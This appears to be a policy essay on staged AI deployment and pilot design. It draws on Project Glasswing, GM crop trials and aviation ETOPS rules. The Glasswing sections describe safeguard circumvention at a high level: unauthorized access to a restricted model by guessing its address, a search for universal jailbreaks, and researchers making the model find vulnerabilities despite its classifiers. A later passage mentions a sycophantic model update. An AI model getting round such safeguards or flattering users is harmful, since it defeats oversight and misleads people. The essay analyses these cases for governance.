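Police have recorded road accidents for decades, so Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers almost immediately. Crashes are also hard to hide for long, as the Cruise case showed. Driving data is limited, though, because companies choose where and when their cars drive, and researchers have to reconstruct the human comparison group from other records.

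Medicine has the best methods, because doctors already accept that a new treatment needs a controlled trial. But the outcomes that matter can take years to appear, and researchers are tempted to use quicker substitutes, such as errors in notes or agreement with a doctor. Utah's pilot had no comparison group of patients who renewed their prescriptions the usual way, although the state could have created one by assigning patients at random.

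In finance, customers often can't see the harm, and banks keep their records private. A sandbox would be a good place to require tests with matched applications, like the tests run on the mortgage models, because the regulator already has access to the firm.

### Decisions based on the results

Some regulators have used what they learned, mostly in the same sector. The Airlock's findings have gone to the British commission on AI in healthcare, and the new mental health round will build on the commission's recommendations. In Utah, the office that runs the pilots published a draft law on clinical AI on 24 November 2026. Nonalgorithmic explains that, under the draft, checking a sample of an AI's decisions would not count as meaningful review by a clinician. The later phases of Doctronic's pilot would therefore still need a temporary agreement with the state. The law would give the sandbox a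 firmer legal basis without assuming that AI can safely work alone.

Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, but there is no sign yet that another state has based a decision on Utah's data. The data would not yet support such a decision, because a doctor approved every renewal they cover.

The FCA's scheme has had the widest influence. More than 50 countries have introduced financial sandboxes, most of them before Cornelli and colleagues published their results. Those governments copied the design of the British sandbox without evidence that it had made consumers safer.

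## Can a general-purpose AI model be limited to a few sectors at first?

California could confine Cruise's first paid rides to one part of San Francisco because a car has a physical location. A general-purpose AI model can serve a pupil, a loan officer and a hacker at the same moment from the same data centre, and its developer may not know which of them sent a given request. Anyone who wants to allow the model in some sectors before others therefore has to limit who may use it, which requests it answers, or what its users get back.

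A regulator can limit how banks or hospitals use AI without changing the model. For example, it can forbid banks from letting AI decide on loans, whichever company supplies the AI, and a bank that disobeys could lose its licence. Criminals don't operate under a licence, so the company that runs the model has to limit their use of it. Anthropic tried to do this in 2026 by giving people who defend computer systems access to its strongest models before anyone else.

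### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding *vulnerabilities*, flaws in software that an attacker can use to break in or cause damage, and at writing *exploits*, the code that takes advantage of them. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison with its public model Opus 4.6. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the test.

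Defenders need the same skill as attackers, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received the model for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

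After 45 days, Anthropic reported in its *Project Glasswing* update (2026) of 22 May that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This comparison is good evidence that the restricted model gave partners something the public one did not, although it covers a single program and Mozilla may not have searched equally hard both times.

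On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations where an attack could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

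The limit on users had already failed once. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes how a small group in a private chat channel got into Mythos Preview on the day of the April announcement by guessing its web address. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the group still had access about two weeks later but had not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the group had affected its core systems.

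That leak did no known damage, but every extra organisation adds people who might let an outsider in. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance of a leak in a given month. The chance of at least one leak that month is then about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The partners and Anthropic soon discovered that the slow part of security work was now dealing with vulnerabilities after they had been found. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, report it, write a repair (a *patch*) and get people to install it. The problem was worst for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

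The next table compares Anthropic's numbers of reports and patches for open-source software in May and November. The May figures are from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures are from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates from time to time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
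| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The backlog may include false alarms that need no patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without independent checks.

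Critics have also questioned the rest of the record. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of findings. He calls this "a staggering failure" and notes that the list had gained just 15 fixes since September. But the public list seems to be a poor guide to how much patching went on, because the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months. Garrity had quoted the 421 in an earlier article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and could not reconcile it with the list. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

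Garrity's evidence on quality is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that of the first 34 Stenberg assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. Their confirmation rate can be so much higher than Stenberg's partly because the firms count a flaw as valid even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

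Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities he attributes to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. We would also expect this if the programme had worked, since defenders were supposed to fix the vulnerabilities before anyone else found them. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how often attackers would have found the same vulnerabilities.

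Companies that could change their own code did much better than volunteers. Business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Security in the three weeks after Anthropic launched it. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, which was publicly available and weaker than Mythos Preview. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but defenders with staff to write patches seem to gain more from a public model than overworked volunteers do from a stronger one that isn't public.

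### How long the defenders' head start lasted

The case for withholding the model depends on how soon others have something similar. Willison thought giving trusted teams extra time was worth the delay for everyone else. But on 30 April, 23 days after Glasswing began, the UK's AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview.

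That difference is far too small to rank the two models. AISI reports that in later tests a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack six times in ten, and GPT-5.5 three times in ten. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete a second, harder simulation. Both simulations used small networks without active defences.

Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally available. But OpenAI had limited the same skill in a different way. It put guardrails against misuse on the public version, and gave a version with fewer guardrails to researchers and organisations it had vetted, so that they could look for bugs and study malicious software.

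On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. One company nearly had one already, and defenders had to prepare for the first competing model as well as for the time when such models became common.

Anthropic itself ended the exclusive period after nine weeks. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. A week earlier it had written that, to its knowledge, no developer had the safeguards such a release would need. It explained the change by citing months of improvement, and later said it had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether new test results determined the release date.

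### From choosing users to blocking requests

Anyone could use Fable 5, but it did not answer some kinds of request. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detected one, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

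A limit on requests inconveniences many harmless users. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers catch 99% of those but also divert 4% of harmless sessions. They would divert about 400 harmless sessions for every malicious one. That is tolerable if the second-best model can answer most of the questions, but it is a serious problem for a biologist whose whole job falls in a blocked area. Anthropic blocked most biology and chemistry requests because its models had become good at predicting how changes to a harmless virus affect its outer shell, which is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design dangerous viruses. It planned a programme to give a small number of biomedical researchers access without those blocks.

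The safeguards also have to withstand attempts to get around them, known as *jailbreaking*. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success is compatible with up to three successes per 1,000 hours, and the public can easily spend 100,000 hours trying. Anthropic acknowledged that somebody would probably find one eventually. It hoped to make the search so slow and expensive that it could catch attackers first, and began keeping records of all use for 30 days to help detect them.

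In August Anthropic added a limit on what users receive. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. A customer can't ask such a product to write an exploit. This is probably safer than direct access, but a patch reveals where the flaw is, so the risk depends largely on whether customers scan only their own software.

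Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing's members are moving to one of these levels. This is at least more orderly than the first two months, when organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

### The government withdraws two models

Within three days of its release, Fable 5 was the subject of a dispute with the US government. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told administration officials about this on 11 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

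On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry.

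Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own investigation, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the directive kept people from using a model because of something they could already do with others. In the government's defence, officials could not know on the first day whether a more serious weakness lay behind the one Amazon had found. Waiting was also reversible, since Anthropic hosted the model and could switch it back on.

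The government cleared Mythos 5 on 26 June for what its letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), called "certain trusted partners", all of them American organisations. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming work more often.

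An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) puts the review period at up to 30 days and calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI, for example, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed threshold for withdrawing a model.

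### Who gets to go first

A developer that chooses a model's first users gives them an advantage over their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage among security companies, alongside talent and data. A security firm outside the programme could lose customers to one inside it, even if the outside firm had better staff. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because it planned to charge its partners for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out.

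Anthropic's choice of organisations was defensible. Repairing software that 100 million people depend on protects far more people than repairing one hospital's booking system, including people whose own organisations have no access to the model. The harder objection is that outsiders could not check the choice or its results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company had withheld the details and was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had good reason to withhold some details, since information about an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but that reason does not apply to figures on how many flaws each partner had fixed. Anthropic had suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

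Developers can control access only if they keep the model on their own computers. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in response to a letter. If it had published their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with a copy could have kept using the models and removed the safeguards. A staged release also ends once another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, whatever safeguards the first developer has built. Developers can therefore gain time by restricting access, but they can't control how much.

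### OpenAI's case for releasing gradually to everyone

OpenAI had tried another kind of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It feared that people would use the model to produce misleading text, so in February it published only a small version. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have halted the release at any stage, but it could not withdraw the versions people had already downloaded.

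In 2023 OpenAI argued for releasing a series of increasingly capable systems, so that people and institutions could see the benefits and problems of each and adapt before the next arrived. This approach limits the model's capability instead of the number of users. Every sector can try each model at once, and the developer learns about uses it hadn't thought of.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update illustrates both sides of that argument. Ordinary users exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, but the update was already in general use by then. Finding a fault this late may be acceptable for a model that flatters people, but it would not be for one that helped them break into hospitals, because a single user could do great damage before the developer learned of it. The case for starting with chosen users is therefore strongest where a few people can do most of the harm.

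### What guided the wider release

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as an example of limiting a release in order to learn, but its main purpose was to give defenders time. Anthropic did learn from it that repairs were the bottleneck, so it changed its plans. In June it said it would move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of credits, mainly to help patch and strengthen open-source software. In October it launched a scanner that checks projects at their maintainers' request, but the maintainers have to sort the results themselves, so the bottleneck remains for people like Stenberg.

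Glasswing could provide little evidence about when the public should have such a model. Its members were vetted organisations using a model without the restrictions that a public version would need, so even years of good behaviour would not have shown whether the classifiers could stop a determined attacker. Anthropic had to test that elsewhere, and in April it said it would first try new safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview. This order was sensible, but attackers have less reason to work hard to break a weaker model, so safeguards that hold on it may fail on a stronger one. Amazon's discovery came after the stronger model was public, and it led directly to a better classifier.

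Glasswing was no guide to most other sectors. When Fable 5 came out, schools, banks and clinics could all start using it on the same day. Anthropic had restricted requests that might help someone build a weapon, attack a network or copy the model as a competitor. Those restrictions would not protect a pupil who stops thinking for herself or a family whose mortgage application is assessed by a biased model.

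Classifiers could in principle divert mortgage decisions to a human or a more thoroughly tested model. But a request to summarise an applicant's documents is hard to distinguish from ordinary office work, and a bank annoyed by the block could switch to another supplier. The bank's regulator can see how the bank uses the model's output and can apply the same rule to every model. Gradual adoption in schools, banking or medicine therefore depends mostly on the authorities that already oversee those sectors, even when a single company controls the model.

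## How should an AI pilot programme be designed?

An authority that wants to learn from a pilot should first write down the decision it will have to make afterwards and which results would lead to which choice. Organisations that try AI often skip this step. Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, observe that early trials are often informal and vary between teams, so the results are hard to compare or reuse. The British government was much more careful when it had to decide about genetically modified crops.

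### A trial built for a decision

In the late 1990s, seed companies wanted to sell British farmers genetically modified (GM) crops that could survive a powerful weedkiller. A farmer could then spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, worried about the insects and birds that depend on those weeds. In 1998 the government agreed to test the crops on working farms before deciding whether to allow commercial growing.

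The researchers stated their hypothesis before they had results. Firbank and colleagues (2003) explain in *An introduction to the Farm-Scale Evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* that they were testing whether GM and conventional management had the same effect on the number and variety of weeds and invertebrates. They also published the design. Squire, one of the scientists, writes in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that this exposed it to years of attack. But it also meant nobody could quietly switch to a more convenient measure later.

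A later analysis of the trials shows why that matters. Firbank, Rothery and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks*, made 36 comparisons, covering 12 weed species in each of three crops. Three showed a significant difference before anyone had sown the GM crops, which could only be due to chance. With a 5% threshold, we would expect about two such false alarms. A researcher free to choose among 36 measures after seeing the results could nearly always find one that supported the conclusion they favoured.

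Each farmer split a field in two and grew the GM crop in one half, chosen at random, and a conventional variety in the other. The researchers treated each crop as a separate experiment, which proved essential because different crops had opposite results.

| Crop | Weed growth late in the season | Weed seeds in the soil after one year | After two years | Government's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
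| Beet | 67–83% lower | 21% lower | 5% lower (could be chance) | Oppose |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67–83% lower | 22% lower | 20% lower | Oppose |
| Maize | 82% higher | 23% higher | 33% higher | Allow, with conditions |

*GM half of the field compared with the conventional half. The first column of results comes from* *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (2003)*, and the seed counts from* Firbank and colleagues*.*

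An average over all three crops would have hidden the benefit in maize. An AI model could likewise help staff with simple benefit claims and mislead them on complicated ones, so a pilot needs enough cases of each kind to measure the effects separately.

The trial answered a narrow question. A committee of MPs complained that it had not properly measured crop yields and had compared GM crops only with conventional farming. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society clashes with UK Parliamentary Committee over farm scale GM trials* (2004) reports that the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, called the criticisms "misleading". A trial can reasonably leave some questions out if the people making the final decision get the answers elsewhere. The government also commissioned a review of the science, a study of costs and benefits, and a public debate.

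### The comparison that was about to disappear

The maize result had a more serious weakness. In three-quarters of the maize fields, farmers had sprayed the conventional half with atrazine, a weedkiller so effective that almost any alternative would leave more weeds. The European Union was already withdrawing atrazine, so in those fields the trial had compared GM maize with a way of farming that would soon be illegal.

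The MPs' committee called the comparison invalid and wanted a new trial before anyone planted the crop commercially, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). Scientists led by Joe Perry, the trials' statistician, reanalysed the existing data instead. The Independent reported that they found about 1.5 times as much wildlife in GM maize fields as in conventional fields sprayed with other weedkillers, a smaller advantage than in the original comparison. The evidence was limited, because only four of the fields they analysed had not been sprayed with any weedkiller from atrazine's chemical family.

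A pilot should compare AI with what people would otherwise be doing when any decision to adopt it takes effect. If a benefits agency is about to replace its twenty-year-old software, it should test the AI against the new software. Otherwise it may credit the AI with an improvement that any modern system would bring.

### Choosing places without choosing winners

*Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations* (Perry, Rothery and colleagues, 2003) explains that the researchers chose farms to represent the range of British geography and farming intensity. Governments often choose pilot sites very differently.

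Since the 1980s, China has tried out policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 such experiments. More than 80% took place in areas that were richer than the rest. Nearly half of this bias came from political incentives. For example, local politicians with good prospects of promotion were keener to take part, and patronage influenced which sites ministers chose.

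Local governments also tried harder during the experiments, spending almost 5% more in the policy's field. This increase did not recur when the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem. Policies were much more likely to become national policy if they were tested in favoured places, or if their test sites received a windfall from land sales that had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After the national rollout, places that resembled the test sites benefited more than others.

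A pilot can greatly overstate the benefit of AI if its offices are not representative. Suppose AI advice lowers the rate of mistakes by 2 percentage points in well-run offices and raises it by 1 point in struggling ones. If 80% of pilot offices are well run, the pilot finds an average improvement of 1.4 points. If only 40% of all offices are well run, the average improvement nationwide is 0.2 points, and most offices make more mistakes than before.

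The authority should therefore choose pilot sites at random from the full list, and give them no staff, money or training that later sites won't receive. Wang and Yang note that other researchers found much less selection of favourable sites among the American states that lead policy innovation, so the bias can be avoided.

### Random assignment and staggered introduction

Once an authority has chosen the offices for its pilot, it can decide which of them get the AI by drawing lots, which is called *random assignment*. If offices volunteered instead, those that did so may have better managers or lighter workloads, and comparing them with the others would mix up those advantages with the effect of the AI. Drawing lots still leaves some chance differences between the two groups, but these shrink as the number of offices grows.

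The authority can randomly assign the AI to individual claims, members of staff or whole offices. Assigning it by claim gives the most precise result, but someone who has seen the AI's advice on Monday's claims may decide Tuesday's differently, even without it. Assigning it by office avoids most of this problem but requires more offices.

With *staggered introduction*, every office eventually gets the AI, in random order, and the offices still waiting serve as the comparison group. This suits an authority that can't train everyone at once, but the authority must compare offices on the same dates. If a change in the law makes claims simpler and errors fall everywhere from 6% to 5%, an office that looked only at its own record would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to the AI. England's smart motorway pilot had a similar problem, because variable speed limits were introduced before drivers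 could use the hard shoulder. Once every office has the AI, no comparison group remains, so staggered introduction is a poor way to detect harms that take years to appear.

Researchers choose the number of sites with a *power analysis*, which estimates how likely a trial is to detect an effect of a given size. The designers of the crop trials settled on about 60 fields per crop over three years. Perry and colleagues report that this was more than three times as many replicates as in any of 82 comparable ecological experiments.

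The length of a pilot also matters. The first analysis found no lasting difference in the seeds left in the soil after maize. The increase in the table became clear only when the researchers had more samples from the following two years.

### How twin-engine planes earned longer routes

A pilot programme needs a rule for what happens next, and aviation has a good one. American airlines could normally fly twin-engine planes only on routes within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the plane's speed on one engine, because a second engine failure far out over the ocean would be fatal. As engines improved, airlines wanted to cross the Atlantic by more direct routes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, up to 120 minutes in 1985 and up to 180 in 1988. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes*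 (2007) describes how a plane and an airline qualified for each step.

The main measure is how often engines shut down in flight. The limits in the table come from the rule's technical text, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. The last column is a calculation that assumes the two engines fail independently.

| Longest flight to an airport on one engine | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's normal experience | Chance that the second engine also fails on the way |
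|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | One year with that type of plane and engine | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | One year at 120 minutes | 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | Approval for 180 minutes | 1 in 25,000 |

The limit on engine shutdowns gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. Shutdowns also happen often enough to measure. Defense Daily calculates that even at the lowest rate, an engine would shut down once in about 6,200 eight-hour flights, which is far more often than planes crash.

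Planes normally need 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA assesses them. In that time, we would expect 12 or 13 shutdowns at a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, and five at a rate of 0.02. An engine whose true rate was 0.05 would have about a 1.5% chance of five or fewer shutdowns, so the FAA is unlikely to mistake a mediocre engine for a good one.

*Incident reporting* is part of the same rule. The manufacturer has to list every unplanned shutdown, with its circumstances and cause, and any loss of power in an engine that kept running. It must then normally correct each cause it can identify, unless the shutdown rate is already low enough. An AI pilot should also record near misses, such as wrong advice that staff noticed in time.

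After approval, the FAA tracks the average rate over the past 12 months for all planes of that type in the world. If it rises above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and can order repairs or withdraw the approval. Pooling the data can warn airlines about problems that another airline has had. Companies that use the same AI model could also pool their data.

The FAA also approves the plane and the airline separately. A reliable engine does not help much if the airline maintains it badly. An AI pilot programme needs two similar approvals, one for the model version and one for the office that uses it.

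Twin-engine planes made fewer than 1,000 of these long flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over that period the engine shutdown rate fell by more than half. Engines were improving anyway, so we can't tell how much of the drop the rule caused.

The rule has one exception that AI companies would probably ask for. With the Boeing 777, the FAA began to approve new planes for long routes without the usual service record. Instead, the manufacturer had to show that it had removed the faults of its earlier planes, pass demanding tests, and keep reporting and fixing problems after launch. An AI supplier with a new model every few months could make the same request, but its case would be weaker, because engineers understand why engines fail much better than anyone understands why language models do, and models may behave differently in tests than in use.

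### Evaluation, publication and an end date

In the crop trials, no single organisation controlled both the evidence and the decision. Research institutes collected the data under the supervision of a steering committee, and a scientific journal had other experts review the papers. A separate advisory committee then told ministers what the results meant. In January 2004 it warned that two of the three crops would harm wild plants if farmers grew them as in the trial, according to Times Higher Education's *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial* (2004). The companies that sold the crops did none of this work, whereas companies in the AI Airlock and Utah's pilot assessed their own products.

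Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, propose independent technical experts for AI sandboxes and a final report that a company can show to auditors. They also summarise OECD advice that regulators should set entry and exit conditions in advance and collect data throughout. Waseem and colleagues say the sandbox software should record who approved each step, so that outsiders can check what happened.

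Before authorities know a pilot's results, they should promise to publish them. Wang and Yang find that failed policy experiments in China usually just stop expanding, and that the government rarely cancels them openly. Other regions may then repeat the mistake. If an authority publishes only its successes, readers will also overestimate how often pilots succeed.

An end date forces a decision about whether to continue. In March 2004, according to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, environment secretary Margaret Beckett agreed in principle that GM maize could be grown until October 2006, when the existing European consent expired. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trial or in another way that did no harm. The companies would have to study how weedkiller use changed on conventional maize, and provide new evidence if they wanted to renew the consent.

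On 31 March, Bayer gave up its GM maize variety. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* quotes the company's complaint that the details of the government's conditions for growing it were still not available, and that another "open-ended period of delay" would make the variety unviable. The conditions were sensible, but the government could have worked out the details while the trial was running.

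### Who bears the risk?

Van de Poel argues that new technologies need ethical scrutiny similar to that of medical experiments. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog, introduces this argument by contrasting a new cancer drug, which nobody would sell without years of trials, with the iPhone, which Apple launched without any study of its effects on society.

Van de Poel derives his conditions for a responsible experiment from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people and treat them justly. Some conditions concern safety. There should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and the experimenters should contain the risks, expand the experiment deliberately and be able to stop it. Others concern the people exposed to the experiment. The experimenters should inform them, give them some influence over it and let them withdraw, and a democratically legitimate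 body should approve it. The experimenters should also give vulnerable people extra protection, share the risks and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

If AI makes a benefits agency's decisions cheaper, taxpayers gain, but the people who lose from a wrong refusal are among the poorest in the country. It is fairer to include poor areas in the pilot and correct wrong decisions there quickly than to run it only in prosperous areas. A pilot limited to prosperous areas would also teach the agency little about how the AI treats everyone else.

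The right to withdraw from a pilot gives people little choice if using it puts them at a disadvantage, for example if a claimant who refuses the AI must wait two more months for a decision.

Bystanders often can't consent. A driverless taxi company can't ask every pedestrian, and a farmer can't keep pollen off neighbouring land. Approval by an elected body is the best available substitute, whatever the law requires, but it should come before the decision. When Beckett announced her decision, the MP Andrew George complained that Parliament could debate it only afterwards.

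Compensation matters most for people who had no say. Beckett said that if farmers without GM crops lost money through no fault of their own, the GM industry would have to pay any compensation. Hosting the trials could also leave farmers worse off. The government asked the host farmers not to sow oilseed rape in 2003 because, Squire recalls, the scientists could not guarantee that leftover GM seed would stay below a proposed limit of 0.5% of a new crop, even two years later.

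Some people dislike experiments even when they have no objection to what is being tested. Meyer, Heck and colleagues reported in 2019 on 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital could remind doctors of safety steps on their badges or on a poster. People generally accepted either option for all patients, but many objected when the hospital assigned patients to the two options at random to find out which worked better.

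In a 2020 paper, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike the worst option in it. If they are right, an agency that tests only acceptable options should meet little extra opposition for running an experiment. Heck and colleagues then found that many participants rated the experiment below even the option they liked less, so the question is not settled.

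The moral objection to such experiments is weak when nobody knows which option is better. An agency that gives AI to every office at once exposes more people to the same uncertainty and learns less from it. But the agency should still take the objection seriously, because many people assume that experts already know the answer, and informing them properly includes explaining why experts don't.

### An illustration: AI advice on benefit claims

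The numbers in this example are invented. An agency has 200 offices, and each decides 500 housing support claims a month. An AI system would read each claim and advise whether to pay, but a member of staff would still decide. At present, 6% of decisions wrongly refuse or underpay someone. This rate varies between offices, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The agency wants to know whether to use the AI everywhere.

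Before the pilot starts, the agency tests the AI on fictional claims that differ only in details such as the applicant's neighbourhood. It also publishes the pilot's design and sets aside money for compensation.

The pilot selects 60 offices by lot, in the right proportions of large and small offices and of rich and poor areas. A second draw assigns the AI to 30 of them for ten months, and the other 30 serve as the comparison. Staff in the offices with the AI work without it one day a week, and a separate check of that day's decisions shows whether their own skills are declining.

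**Measurement.** Each month, independent reviewers decide 20 randomly chosen claims from each office again, without knowing whether the AI gave advice. That makes 200 claims per office and 12,000 in total. The standard error of the difference between the two groups, a measure of how far chance could move it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{30}\left(\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{200} + 0.015^2\right)} \approx 0.0058,$$

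or 0.58 percentage points. The first term in the bracket reflects which claims the reviewers happen to pick, and the second reflects the differences between offices. If the agency reviewed the same 12,000 claims in only six offices, the standard error would be 1.3 points, because more claims can't make up for having so few offices.

The agency switches the AI off everywhere if, at any monthly check, the error rate so far is more than 3 percentage points higher in the offices that use it than in those that don't. If the AI raised errors by 5 points, this rule would have nearly a 90% chance of stopping it after one month. If the AI changed nothing, the chance of a false alarm would be about 2%. If a claimant loses their home after a wrong refusal that the AI recommended, the office responsible stops using the AI until investigators find the cause. If they find the same cause in a second office,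 the whole pilot stops.

The agency expands the pilot only if claimants get decisions at least a week sooner and it can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rise in errors above a fixed limit. As with the planes, the limit gets stricter at the next step.

| Stage | Offices with AI | Offices without | Rise the agency must rule out | Largest measured rise that passes | Chance that a harmless AI passes the error test |
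|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 2 points | about 1.0 point | 96% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 point | about 0.5 points | 93% |

An AI that really raised errors by the full 2 points in the first stage, or 1 point in the second, would have about a 5% chance of passing. If the supplier replaces the model, the new version must first do at least as well as the old one on claims the reviewers have already decided. The agency then restarts the current stage.

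Every applicant learns about the pilot and can ask for a decision without AI, with no extra delay. The reviewers still count people who opt out in their office's group, because their claims may be unusually difficult. In both groups, anyone the reviewers find was underpaid gets the full amount. At a 6% error rate, that would be about 720 people in the first stage.

The 30 offices would make about 120,000 decisions with AI advice. If the AI raised errors by 2 points, 2,400 more people would lose money they were entitled to, and the reviewers would see only a small fraction of these cases. The agency therefore rechecks every refusal and reduced payment in those offices if the AI fails the test. With the same rise in errors, using the AI in all 200 offices would harm about 24,000 people a year.

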